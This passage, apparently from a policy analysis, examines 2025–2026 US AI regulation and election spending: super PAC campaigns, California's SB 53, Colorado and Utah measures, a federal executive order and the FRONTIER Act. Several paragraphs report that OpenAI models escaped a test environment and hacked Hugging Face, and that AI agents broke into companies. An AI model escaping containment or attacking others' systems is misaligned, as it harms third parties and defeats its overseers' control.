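The lightning-rod view better explains where the money went. Leading the Future's first major target was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for an open seat in Congress, New York's 12th district in Manhattan. The group named him as a target in November 2025, after the legislature had passed the act but before the governor signed it in December, and continued its campaign against him after the signing.

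Leading the Future's ads had little to do with AI safety. They attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software helps federal agents carry out deportations. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, is one of Leading the Future's backers. According to Common Dreams, former Palantir employees told Fast Company that the ad was highly deceptive because the company was less involved in deportations when Bores worked there.

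Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, spent more than $8 million against Bores, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, which draws on federal records. His supporters spent more. Sledge's (2026) analysis of federal filings for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, puts total spending for and against Bores at $21.3 million, which implies about $13 million in his favor. NDTV Profit's syndicated report, *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, gives a higher figure of $15 million for him, and $8 million against.

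Bores lost the June 2026 primary to Micah Lasher by a few thousand votes. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash against its ads had nearly won him a seat. Leicht has also said that attacking Bores raised his profile. Bores said the spending had helped make AI a more prominent issue.

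Nobody can check Calvin's account without knowing how Bores would have done if both networks had stayed away. A state legislator who has just entered a crowded primary usually polls in single digits, and $13 million or more in friendly advertising would raise the profile of almost anyone. The close result fits Calvin's account, but it fits equally well with the attacks having narrowly defeated a strong candidate with a lot of money behind him. Calvin also notes that Leading the Future did not celebrate, but that may only show that the group had noticed how unpopular it was.

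The choice of Bores is also weaker evidence than it seems that the network was punishing legislators for enacted laws. If it was, Wiener was the natural target, because SB 53 had become law that September and he too was running for Congress. Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's law, was also running for a House seat there. Yet neither NDTV Profit's account of the spending nor *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) mentions a Leading the Future campaign against either of them. Both won in November. Doug Fiefia, the Republican behind the Utah bill that the White House called unfixable, won a state Senate race in June.

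An open seat with several plausible Democrats is a sensible place for a new super PAC to demonstrate its power, and it may have chosen Bores partly because he looked beatable. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the big technology companies, thinks the purpose was to intimidate other lawmakers, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. As in Iowa in 2010, a policy fight seems to have helped existing donors decide whom to attack, which is a much smaller effect of passing bills than creating the donors would be.

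### The money on the other side

Public First launched months after Leading the Future to oppose its attack on AI regulation. Two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead the group. Carson told NOTUS that he wanted candidates to stop fearing that "the Death Star" would appear at their doorstep if they took up AI policy.

Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, Scripps News reports. Anthropic stipulated that its gifts could not be used on elections, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network. But a gift for policy work frees other donations for campaigns. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, was therefore helping to fund the opposition to other developers' investors, and this divides the industry more seriously than an endorsement letter does.

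Democratic organizers founded Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC, with backing from tech workers. It launched in June 2026 to counter groups like Leading the Future and had nearly $400,000 in hand, compared with about $31 million for Leading the Future at the same point, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

Some of Leading the Future's backers then pulled away. After the Bores race, Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million amid protests from OpenAI employees. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the group's only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not donate again. NDTV Profit reports both decisions. The protests followed the attack on Bores, so in this case at least, the opponents' show of strength lost them some support.

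### What the filings show

Sledge found that the two main networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, more than 40 percent of it on the Bores race. After that, they were almost absent from contested races. By late October, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to competitive general elections.

Bot Mutiny, a site that summarizes AI news, gives more of The Intercept's figures in *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). According to these figures, the network had spent $7.4 million on general-election races by October 26, 31 percent of it in competitive ones, and Public First had spent $1.1 million. These numbers are consistent with Sledge's 5 percent. Leading the Future's $2.3 million in competitive races is about 4 percent of the combined $59.2 million, and counting all of Public First's late spending as competitive would raise the share to just under 6 percent.

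| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Announced fundraising | More than $140m by April 2026 (Axios) | $80m for its nonprofit (Scripps News) |
| Spent on primaries | $27.4m | About $23m, the rest of Sledge's total |
| Spent on general elections by October 26 | $7.4m (Bot Mutiny) | $1.1m (Bot Mutiny) |
| Total reported after the election | At least $54m (NDTV Profit) | More than $63m, its own figure (NDTV Profit) |
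| Backed candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled (NDTV Profit) | 10 of 17 (NDTV Profit) |

UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* takes the $27.4 million figure from TechCrunch. That figure is consistent with the more than $24 million through June that Rep. Lieu's office attributes to federal filings. It is also consistent with WYSU (2026), which cites the nonprofit OpenSecrets and reports that AI-focused super PACs had spent $43.3 million on congressional races by mid-July.

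The post-election totals add up to about $117 million, roughly twice what the filings showed eight days before the vote. Late spending explains some of the gap. Public First's total is more than two and a half times its direct spending as of that date, so it probably includes spending such as issue advertising, which does not tell people how to vote. The filings are a safer basis for comparing the two sides, and they show Leading the Future outspending Public First by less than 50%.

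The filings also don't always show who provided the services Leading the Future paid for, because more than $30 million of its spending went through newly created Delaware companies. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the Federal Election Commission in May, but the commission lacked the quorum to act.

These totals exclude Meta's committees, which spend on state races. The news aggregator Particle News reports that Meta gave $45 million to the American Technology Excellence Project and $65 million to new partisan committees. These sums are doubtful, because the $65 million may include the $45 million. If even the $45 million is right, Meta alone had put into state politics, within a few million dollars, as much as Leading the Future's main committee raised from all donors in 2025. Meta's money is aimed at the state legislatures that would write any future law like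 SB 53.

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, explaining the networks' retreat, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public hated data centers and AI. According to UA.News, Leading the Future says primaries are a better place to spend because candidates are less well known and still forming their views. Both explanations could be true. The network did move money toward safe seats, where winning the primary usually means winning the seat. But it still held $34 million in cash late in October, and when it finally took a risk, on Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, much of the help came through a new super PAC with a different name, Building the Future.

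The networks' ads seldom mentioned AI. For the investigative group Bellingcat, Koltai (2026) analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. One ad from Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, for fighting back against MAGA, Trump's political movement. Another, in Texas, called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior." Such ads are a reasonable way to win a primary, but they give the winner no mandate to act on AI.

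Campaign spending may not even win candidates' support for the funders' positions. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million for Byron Donalds, the Republican who became governor-elect of Florida, but he ended up supporting state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose. McAdams also won and has called for federal guardrails.

### November 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and several reports credited anger at the AI industry. But the election is poor evidence about the effect of AI money, because Republicans lost nearly everywhere. Miller and colleagues report that Elon Musk spent about $224 million in Texas, where Democrats won almost every statewide race. Graham lost South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points, despite $4.8 million from the Leading the Future network and its offshoot (NDTV Profit gives $4.1 million). A Republican could have lost the state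 that year even without an AI super PAC's involvement.

Public First's results help separate the effect of party from any backlash against industry money. Several of the Republicans it backed also lost, according to UA.News, while it did better with Democrats. If voters had been punishing candidates for taking industry money, Republicans who favored AI safeguards should have done noticeably better than the others. Party seems to have mattered more. The groups' success rates are misleading in the opposite direction, because Leading the Future's 41 of 48 looks far better than Public First's 10 of 17, but Leading the Future chose mostly safe seats.

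The money was also small by the standards of that election. Musk spent more than $445 million in all, and Fairshake spent $166 million.

Polls gave seemingly contradictory pictures of how much voters cared about AI, probably because they asked different questions. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that only 1 percent of voters said AI drove their vote, the lowest share for any option on his list, according to Mills. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23 percent of voters in the NBC News exit poll called data centers crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a major factor. Buchanan's respondents apparently had to pick what mattered most, while NBC's could call any number of things important. Many people evidently dislike data centers but would still rank the economy far above them.

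The NBC numbers are about data centers, but the Daily Caller News Foundation added them up and reported that 56 percent of voters cared about "AI and data centers", which a reader could easily mistake for a vote on AI safety. An August survey of 1,000 adults shows why the two should be kept separate. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, written for Talking Points Memo by the researchers who ran the survey, reports that 65 percent of Americans opposed building data centers in their communities. Asked why, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent quality of life, and 10 percent utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed a general distrust of AI or its makers, and that group would include people worried about jobs or chatbots as well as catastrophic risk.

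The local ballot results were as lopsided as the Senate's vote on the moratorium. Opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 contests, and Mills quotes Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, as seeing little difference between how Democrats and Republicans voted. That agreement did not extend to candidates. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* found that most Republicans opposed having one nearby and still voted Republican. In the August survey, opponents of data centers did lean toward Democratic candidates, even after the researchers accounted for party and ideology. But Trump had spent months promoting data centers, so some people may have come to oppose them because they had already turned against him.

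All this makes the opposition's next moves harder to interpret. The key variable in the earlier model is *p*, the chance that a strict rule will come. Two-thirds of voters told the NBC exit poll that AI would do more harm than good, and Democrats who had campaigned against the industry were about to run Congress. An AI company therefore has good reason to think *p* rose in November 2026, for reasons unrelated to the safety frameworks filed in Sacramento. If lobbying and election spending grow in 2027, the data center revolt will usually be a better explanation than SB 53, though both opponents and admirers of the law will be tempted to attribute the growth to it.

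Losing seats may matter less to the industry than it seems. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said after the election that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Forty-one senators are enough to stop a federal law, and the president can veto one. The 60-vote requirement also protects SB 53, because it applies to a federal ceiling on state rules too. Leading the Future says it will spend again in 2028.

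## Did narrow laws draw less attack than broad ones?

On the inoculation view, narrow laws should draw fewer attacks than broad ones, and three state measures allow a rough check. California's SB 53 and Utah's HB 286 contained nearly the same disclosure duties for the same few companies. Colorado's 2024 AI Act put duties on businesses that used AI in decisions about jobs, schooling or health care. Opponents sued Colorado over its law and left SB 53 alone, which fits the inoculation view. But the Utah bill, about as narrow as SB 53, died after the White House called it "unfixable".

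### What Wiener gave up

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in September 2025 that legislators had narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". Comparing the bill with its July and August versions shows how much they changed.

| Provision | Earlier version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits of large developers | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue above which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
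| Maximum penalty per violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Harm that makes a loss of control reportable | Death, injury or property damage | Death or injury |
| Who can change which companies the law covers | The attorney general, by regulation | The legislature |
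| Deaths or serious injuries in "catastrophic risk" | More than 100 | More than 50 |

Only the last change widened the law. Dropping the audits may matter most. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* points out that without them the state would rarely learn that a company had broken its own safety plan unless an insider spoke up. The committee had approved the stricter bill 10 to 0 in July, so Wiener probably made the cuts to satisfy Newsom and the lobbyists rather than other legislators.

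The cuts did not win over the main opponents. In July, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless amended. All three held the same positions in September, though the committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to react to amendments less than a week old. But the Chamber of Progress and CCIA, a computer industry association, then asked Newsom for a veto, according to Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*. Until then, CCIA had asked only for amendments.

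In a joint letter that the committee reprinted, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet thanked Wiener for his changes, then asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They also complained that the bill demanded too little of smaller developers, which they said can build dangerous models too. Yet according to Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom’s Tech Ties with AI Bill*, legislators had lightened the duties of companies below $500 million partly because the industry asked them to. Different lobbyists may have made the two requests, but a sponsor would have struggled to satisfy both.

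Opponents were quieter about SB 53 than about SB 1047. Investors and trade groups had warned publicly that developers could go to jail under SB 1047. Transformer reports that the complaints about SB 53 concerned paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state rules, and that lobbyists mostly made them in Wiener's office. Narrowing the bill seems to have reduced opponents' effort but hardly changed their stated positions.

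### Where the large companies stood

Reports conflict on whether the large AI companies opposed SB 53. Albergotti wrote in Semafor that AI companies still opposed it, and Fortune later reported that OpenAI had lobbied against the bill. Gizmodo wrote that OpenAI had signaled opposition to California's regulations without naming SB 53.

The legislature's register, the best guide to formal positions, lists more than fifty supporters, five groups opposed and four opposed unless amended. Anthropic is among the supporters, while OpenAI, Google and Meta are not listed on either side. But Google and Meta belonged to trade groups that opposed the bill, so they could stay neutral in public while paying dues to its opponents.

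In a letter to Newsom on August 11, 2025, OpenAI asked California to avoid requirements that duplicated or contradicted those of other democracies, and said it intended to sign the European code of practice (OpenAI, 2025). According to Transformer, OpenAI wanted the state to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would have left SB 53 in place but freed OpenAI from most of it. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, suspected that OpenAI simply wanted fewer bills.

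The enacted law grants a much smaller version of this request, for incident reports only. After Newsom signed, OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created a path toward harmonization with the federal government, and Meta called the law "a positive step". Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, said it had some thoughtful provisions for start-ups but objected that it regulated how companies develop the technology. He added that talks with Congress about a federal standard were encouraging and promised "more to come".

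### Executive Order 14365

The White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) is the main federal attack on state AI laws, and it works through several agencies at once. President Trump signed it on December 11, 2025, ten weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that federal regulations already override it, or that it is otherwise unlawful.

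The Department of Commerce had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with laws on the list would lose their remaining share of a federal broadband program, except the money for building networks. Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their discretionary grants. A state that already had an offending law could keep such a grant by agreeing in writing not to enforce the law during the grant period.

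The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also had to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws. Trump asked his advisers to draft a federal statute, but told them not to override the states' child-safety, data center and procurement rules.

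The order mentions only one state law, Colorado's, as an example of a law that might force models to give false answers to avoid "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. The order's drafters had called SB 53 a burdensome disclosure law, so its absence from the final text suggests that being narrow helped it a little. But two of the order's provisions fit SB 53 well. Commerce's list has to include laws that may compel AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and the proposed FCC standard would cover reporting, which is most of what SB 53 requires.

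Little of this happened on schedule. The Justice Department created its task force on January 9, 2026. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reports that Attorney General Pam Bondi told employees it would let AI companies "be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". Commerce's list and the FTC's statement were due on March 11, but Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found on April 24 that neither had appeared. The Next Web (2026) reported on April 19 that Commerce had published its list on time, but that was probably a mistake, since the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also found in late June that Commerce had published neither the list nor the broadband notice. The provision most threatening to SB 53 falls to the FCC, whose deadline does not start running until Commerce publishes the list.

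By the end of November 2026, no federal body was known to have sued over SB 53 or listed it as onerous. Its absence from a list is weak evidence of tolerance, since Colorado's law was not on a published list either. The lack of a lawsuit is stronger evidence, because the Justice Department did go to court over Colorado's law. But officials may see no need to sue California if Congress will block its law instead. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would block most rules of the kind in SB 53, though it does not mention SB 53.

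At least one narrow disclosure law still drew opposition. In February 2026, two House Republicans, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, sent a letter asking Commerce to consider Colorado's act and New York's RAISE Act for its list (S&P Global Market Intelligence, 2026). The RAISE Act is a frontier safety law much like SB 53. The two lawmakers represent the states whose laws they named, so local politics may explain the choice better than the content of the laws.

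### How companies have lived with SB 53

Within weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI believes it complied. The company said the model's safety report had clarified ambiguous language in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety commitments. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. SB 53 fines companies for breaking their own promises, so a vague promise gives a company some protection.

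A larger test came in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on November 16. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* both describe claims of public nuisance and unfair business practices, and neither mentions a claim under SB 53. The state's first big case against a frontier developer therefore seems to rest on general laws that would exist even if Newsom had vetoed the bill.

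The 2025 cuts to SB 53 may be part of the reason. The July 2025 version would have required a report if losing control of a model caused property damage, which would plausibly have covered an attack on another company's computers. The enacted law leaves out property damage. The hack might still count under the clause on models that deceive their developers, but the state would have to show that it materially raised catastrophic risk.

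OpenAI has since asked for broader coverage. On August 21, its global affairs team called SB 53 an "important foundation", as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports, and proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing. It wants them to look for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements during development.

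The hack explains this reversal much better than eight months of filing reports does. OpenAI had also begun paying for the safeguards anyway. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company described "great cost and delays to frontier research". In the earlier calculation, its compliance cost *c* had fallen, and its gain *g* from making rivals pay had risen. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune that the new rules could give OpenAI a "moat" against smaller competitors, though he thought they might also be needed. A year earlier, OpenAI had warned Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young companies often could not.

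Companies have therefore not treated SB 53 as an intolerable burden, but the published plans may cost them more in future. Before the law passed, Transformer suggested that courts could use the plans to decide what counts as reasonable care, which would make it easier to sue a company that fell short. If that happens, developers may come to dislike a disclosure law they tolerated in its first year.

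### Colorado's broad act

Colorado's SB 24-205 covered far more companies than SB 53. It applied to "high-risk" AI systems, those that play a substantial part in decisions such as who gets a job or medical care. Developers had to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and they had to explain their testing to customers, the public and the state. Businesses that used the systems had to adopt risk policies and assess the systems' effects every year. The law was due to take effect on June 30, 2026.

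xAI sued on April 9. The National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) sets out its arguments. The company claimed that the act would force it to retrain or constrain its Grok model to express Colorado's idea of fairness, in violation of the First Amendment. It also claimed that the state was regulating conduct outside its borders, because a system that affected even one Colorado resident fell under the law. Two weeks later the Justice Department moved to join the case, and the court let it. The department made a different argument, that the act itself compelled and authorized discrimination by race and sex, among other characteristics, in violation of the Equal Protection Clause.

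Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, within five weeks of the first suit and before the court had ruled on the challenges. Broadband Breakfast describes the new law as based on notice, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The replacement is closer to a transparency law than the broad law it replaced. The suits may not have been the only reason for the change, since a law that burdens many local employers has many local opponents.

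Federal pressure continued after the rewrite. On July 1, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on its overdue statement, which proposed that federal law implicitly preempts a law like Colorado's to the extent that the state law conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November, and its reasoning about truthful answers has little bearing on SB 53, which does not dictate models' answers.

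xAI makes a useful comparison because it falls under both states' laws and, given its record on safety testing, had something to lose in California too. It even had a legal argument ready. Its Colorado complaint attacked the disclosure duties there as compelled speech, and a lawyer could say the same of a duty to publish a safety plan. If xAI chose to spend its legal budget on Colorado because that law would have interfered with its product, that is evidence for the inoculation view.

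### Utah's narrow bill

HB 286 differed from SB 53 mainly in adding a child protection plan for chatbots with at least 1 million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, was a Republican and former Google sales manager, so it was hard to present the bill as a Democratic attack on the industry.

The White House opposed the bill anyway, in a letter of February 12, 2026, that Broadband Breakfast attributes to the Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, which deals with state and local governments. The office could have asked for amendments, and the child protection plan was in an area that Trump had told his advisers to leave to the states. Instead, it called the bill "unfixable", which ruled out the kind of bargain Wiener had made in California, in which a sponsor drops provisions and opponents accept the rest.

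Republican voters do not seem to have shared the White House's alarm. In a June primary, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent. Many factors can decide a local primary, but a mass backlash against AI rules should have hurt Fiefia.

| Measure | Breadth | Kind of attack | Outcome by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Narrow: safety plans and incident reports from a few frontier developers | Trade groups sought a veto. A pending federal bill would block similar rules. No known federal suit. | In force and unamended |
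| Colorado SB 24-205 | Broad: duties on developers and users of high-risk systems | Suits by xAI and the Justice Department, criticism in the executive order, proposed FTC statement | Replaced by a notice-based law before any ruling |
| Utah HB 286 | Narrow: close to SB 53, plus child protection plans | White House letter to the Senate majority leader | Died in the state Senate |

The earlier model explains this pattern if some attacks cost more than others. Opponents will send a letter to a friendly legislator even against a rule that barely costs them anything, because the letter costs almost nothing. They save federal lawsuits for laws that impose a large burden, because a lawsuit is expensive and may produce a bad precedent. Being narrow therefore helps a law avoid a court challenge, but it doesn't protect a bill that opponents can stop with a letter. This explanation deserves little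 weight because it was fitted to only three cases after their outcomes were known.

### Two rival explanations

SB 53 may have looked mild only by comparison with SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill. The committee's analysis and SB 53's libertarian admirers both compared the two repeatedly. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10 percent of the computing cost of training a model, and 30 percent for repeat offenses. Because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million, the maximum fine would have been at least about $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat offense, compared with $1 million under SB 53. SB 1047 would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

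SB 1047 probably helped SB 53 pass. Newsom had written in his veto message that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that California would not wait for a catastrophe, which made a second veto awkward. The fight had also shown Wiener which provisions the companies would not accept. None of this explains why nobody sued after the signing, because a judge would not care that an earlier bill had been worse for the companies. The comparison with SB 1047 also did not help HB 286, although its core was nearly the same as SB 53's.

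The other explanation is that California is harder to intimidate than Utah. This explains the difference between the states better than breadth does, since their measures were so similar. Republican leaders in Utah have reason to listen to a Republican White House, while California's Democrats could gain from defying it. The pressure may have worked elsewhere too. Tech Policy Press (2026) counted 29 states that had enacted AI laws by about mid-2026 and says federal efforts may have limited the number of states, though not the total number of laws.

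California is more exposed to pressure from its own companies than from Washington. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90 percent of the national total, and that the money helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said before the signing that Newsom needed money from the tech industry. So the state may have easily resisted Washington but still made concessions to the industry, mostly before the bill became law.

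Colorado is a problem for the intimidation theory because it also had a Democratic governor and still rewrote its law. It is a smaller state with fewer AI companies, which may have made it an easier target, but xAI sued first and the Justice Department then joined the suit. Nobody had brought a similar suit against SB 53.

### How far three cases can go

Colorado's act and California's SB 53 differ in subject as well as breadth, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of breadth. Colorado's act was about discrimination, and the executive order attacked it for embedding "ideological bias" in models. The Justice Department's equal protection claim depends on its discrimination provisions, and SB 53 has nothing like them. A narrow law that only required companies to report on racial bias might have drawn the same suit, while a broad law about cyberattacks might not have.

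Only two of the three measures became law and could be challenged in court. A single federal suit against one of those two, chosen at random, would have had an even chance of targeting the broad one. The measures also differ in which party ran the state and in how long opponents had to act. SB 53 had been in force for only eleven months by the end of November 2026.

Utah is a counterexample to the claim that narrow measures escape attack. The weaker claim, that narrow laws draw less costly attacks once they are in force, fits the evidence but rests on one law. A better test would hold the state and the subject constant and change only the breadth. California could provide one if its legislature adopts the monitoring rules OpenAI requested, because the trade groups that opposed the narrow SB 53 would then have to decide how hard to fight a broader version.

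## Did the first law make the next one easier?

Companies had called SB 53 a first step, and by the end of 2026 that prediction had held up fairly well. Within ten months of Newsom's signature, New York and Illinois had enacted similar laws, Illinois had required the independent audits that Wiener gave up, and members of Congress from both parties had introduced a bill that would let the federal government halt a dangerous model. It is harder to establish how much SB 53 contributed, because the hacking abilities of new models alarmed Washington from April 2026, and in July the public learned that AI agents had broken into real companies.

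### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, so California's law can't have helped it pass. That version was also stricter than SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group whose president is Brad Carson of Public First, says it required reasonable safety protocols and forbade the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Under that version, New York could have challenged the quality of a company's safety plan, whereas California can mostly only check that the company has a plan and follows it.

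Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and the state then amended it to bring it closer to California's law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, describes the transparency provisions of the two laws as substantially identical.

The amended act still goes beyond SB 53 in four ways, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days, and a repeat violation can cost $3 million instead of $1 million. Large developers must keep their ownership filings with the state up to date. The state's Department of Financial Services can also write rules to implement the law, though Bullock doubts that it can regulate Californian software companies very rigorously.

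SB 53 probably made the RAISE Act easier to sign, because companies could hardly tell Hochul that duties they were about to accept in California were unworkable. But it also gave her a milder text to fall back on, and the final law left out the ban on unreasonably risky releases. SB 53 therefore raised the chance of a second mild law in New York and may have lowered the chance of a strict one. We can't be sure, since Hochul might have weakened the bill anyway. Newsom had already vetoed a strict bill, SB 1047, and survived politically.

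Illinois is better evidence that one law leads to a stricter one. SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, has the same framework, reporting and whistleblower duties as SB 53, along with New York's 72-hour deadline, higher penalties and ownership filings. It also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The legislature passed it in May 2026, and it became law in July.

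The audits may be weaker than they sound. Bullock points out that the AI company chooses and pays its own auditor, so auditors will compete to cause their clients the least trouble. The law requires "demonstrated competence" and generally accepted standards, but it gives no agency explicit power to define either. He thinks the provisions are well drafted and attributes the problem to Illinois's limited capacity to run such a program.

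Other states did less. Virginia's SB 384 would originally have licensed independent auditors but was reduced to a requirement that a commission study the idea. Utah's HB 286 failed. Connecticut enacted a broad AI law, SB 5, even though CCIA, the computer industry association, asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it. But SB 5 is not much like SB 53 and was little influenced by it.

By September 2026, California was working on AI auditing again through SB 813 and AB 1405. As first introduced, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers a defense in some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enroll with the state. SB 53 has neither provision. But legislators introduced both bills in early 2025, months before SB 53 passed, so SB 53 could at most have helped them advance.

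### A federal draft with a freeze

The moratorium that the Senate removed in July 2025 offered the states nothing in return for giving up their AI laws. Eleven months later, its supporters were offering a lot. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Obernolte had supported the moratorium and, according to Bullock, had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill to override state laws.

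Bullock found that some of the draft's transparency provisions copy California's SB 53 almost word for word. The draft also used the same computing threshold and gave developers the same 15 days to report an incident. But it added two things that SB 53 lacks. The Department of Commerce could set minimum standards for safety plans, and large frontier developers would have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private auditor licensed by the federal government, to report on their safety practices every six months.

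In return, for three years, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Laws about how people use AI after its release would survive. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override laws such as Illinois's, but this seems to be wrong. Lawyers at DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), thought the draft could preempt all three state frontier laws. A document from Trahan's office, quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), said the draft would "federalize" them. It also listed a California law on publishing summaries of training data among the laws the draft would override.

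Bullock would have accepted Congress replacing state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports with stronger federal rules on the same subjects. But he thought courts would read "specifically regulating" to cover more than those subjects, and he concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written. The Future of Privacy Forum likewise noted that a chatbot law might count as regulating development if it made a company change how it trains or tests a model before release.

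People split over the draft roughly as they had over the moratorium. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two large technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, as supporters, and the AFL-CIO labor federation and Public Citizen among the critics of the draft's preemption. The Democrats who lead the party's House commission on AI said the draft could not be a basis for productive dialogue. Broadband Breakfast reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze, predicting that the industry would use the freeze in court to strike down state measures.

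The trade groups' support is informative because they gave it before the July break-ins. They were willing to back a bill with federal audits if it also preempted state laws. Legislators had cut audits from SB 53 in 2025 to address opposition, so at least part of the industry would now accept, in exchange for preemption, something it had previously just refused. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026), who works at the technology policy think tank TechFreedom, thinks supporters of preemption can't get it without a bipartisan deal.

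### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors split the draft into eleven bills and introduced the safety part, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026. They had spent seven weeks narrowing the preemption and sharpening the audits, according to a Trahan release reproduced by Capitol Releases. Bullock, who had criticized the June draft, called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still wanted changes.

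The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, places more requirements on developers that earn and spend more. Any company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and notify the government of a critical safety incident within 72 hours. A company that also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must publish a safety plan that meets federal minimum requirements, register with the government, and hire an outside auditor every year. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also let a licensed verifier judge whether their safeguards are good enough, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

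| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | Illinois SB 315 | June federal draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
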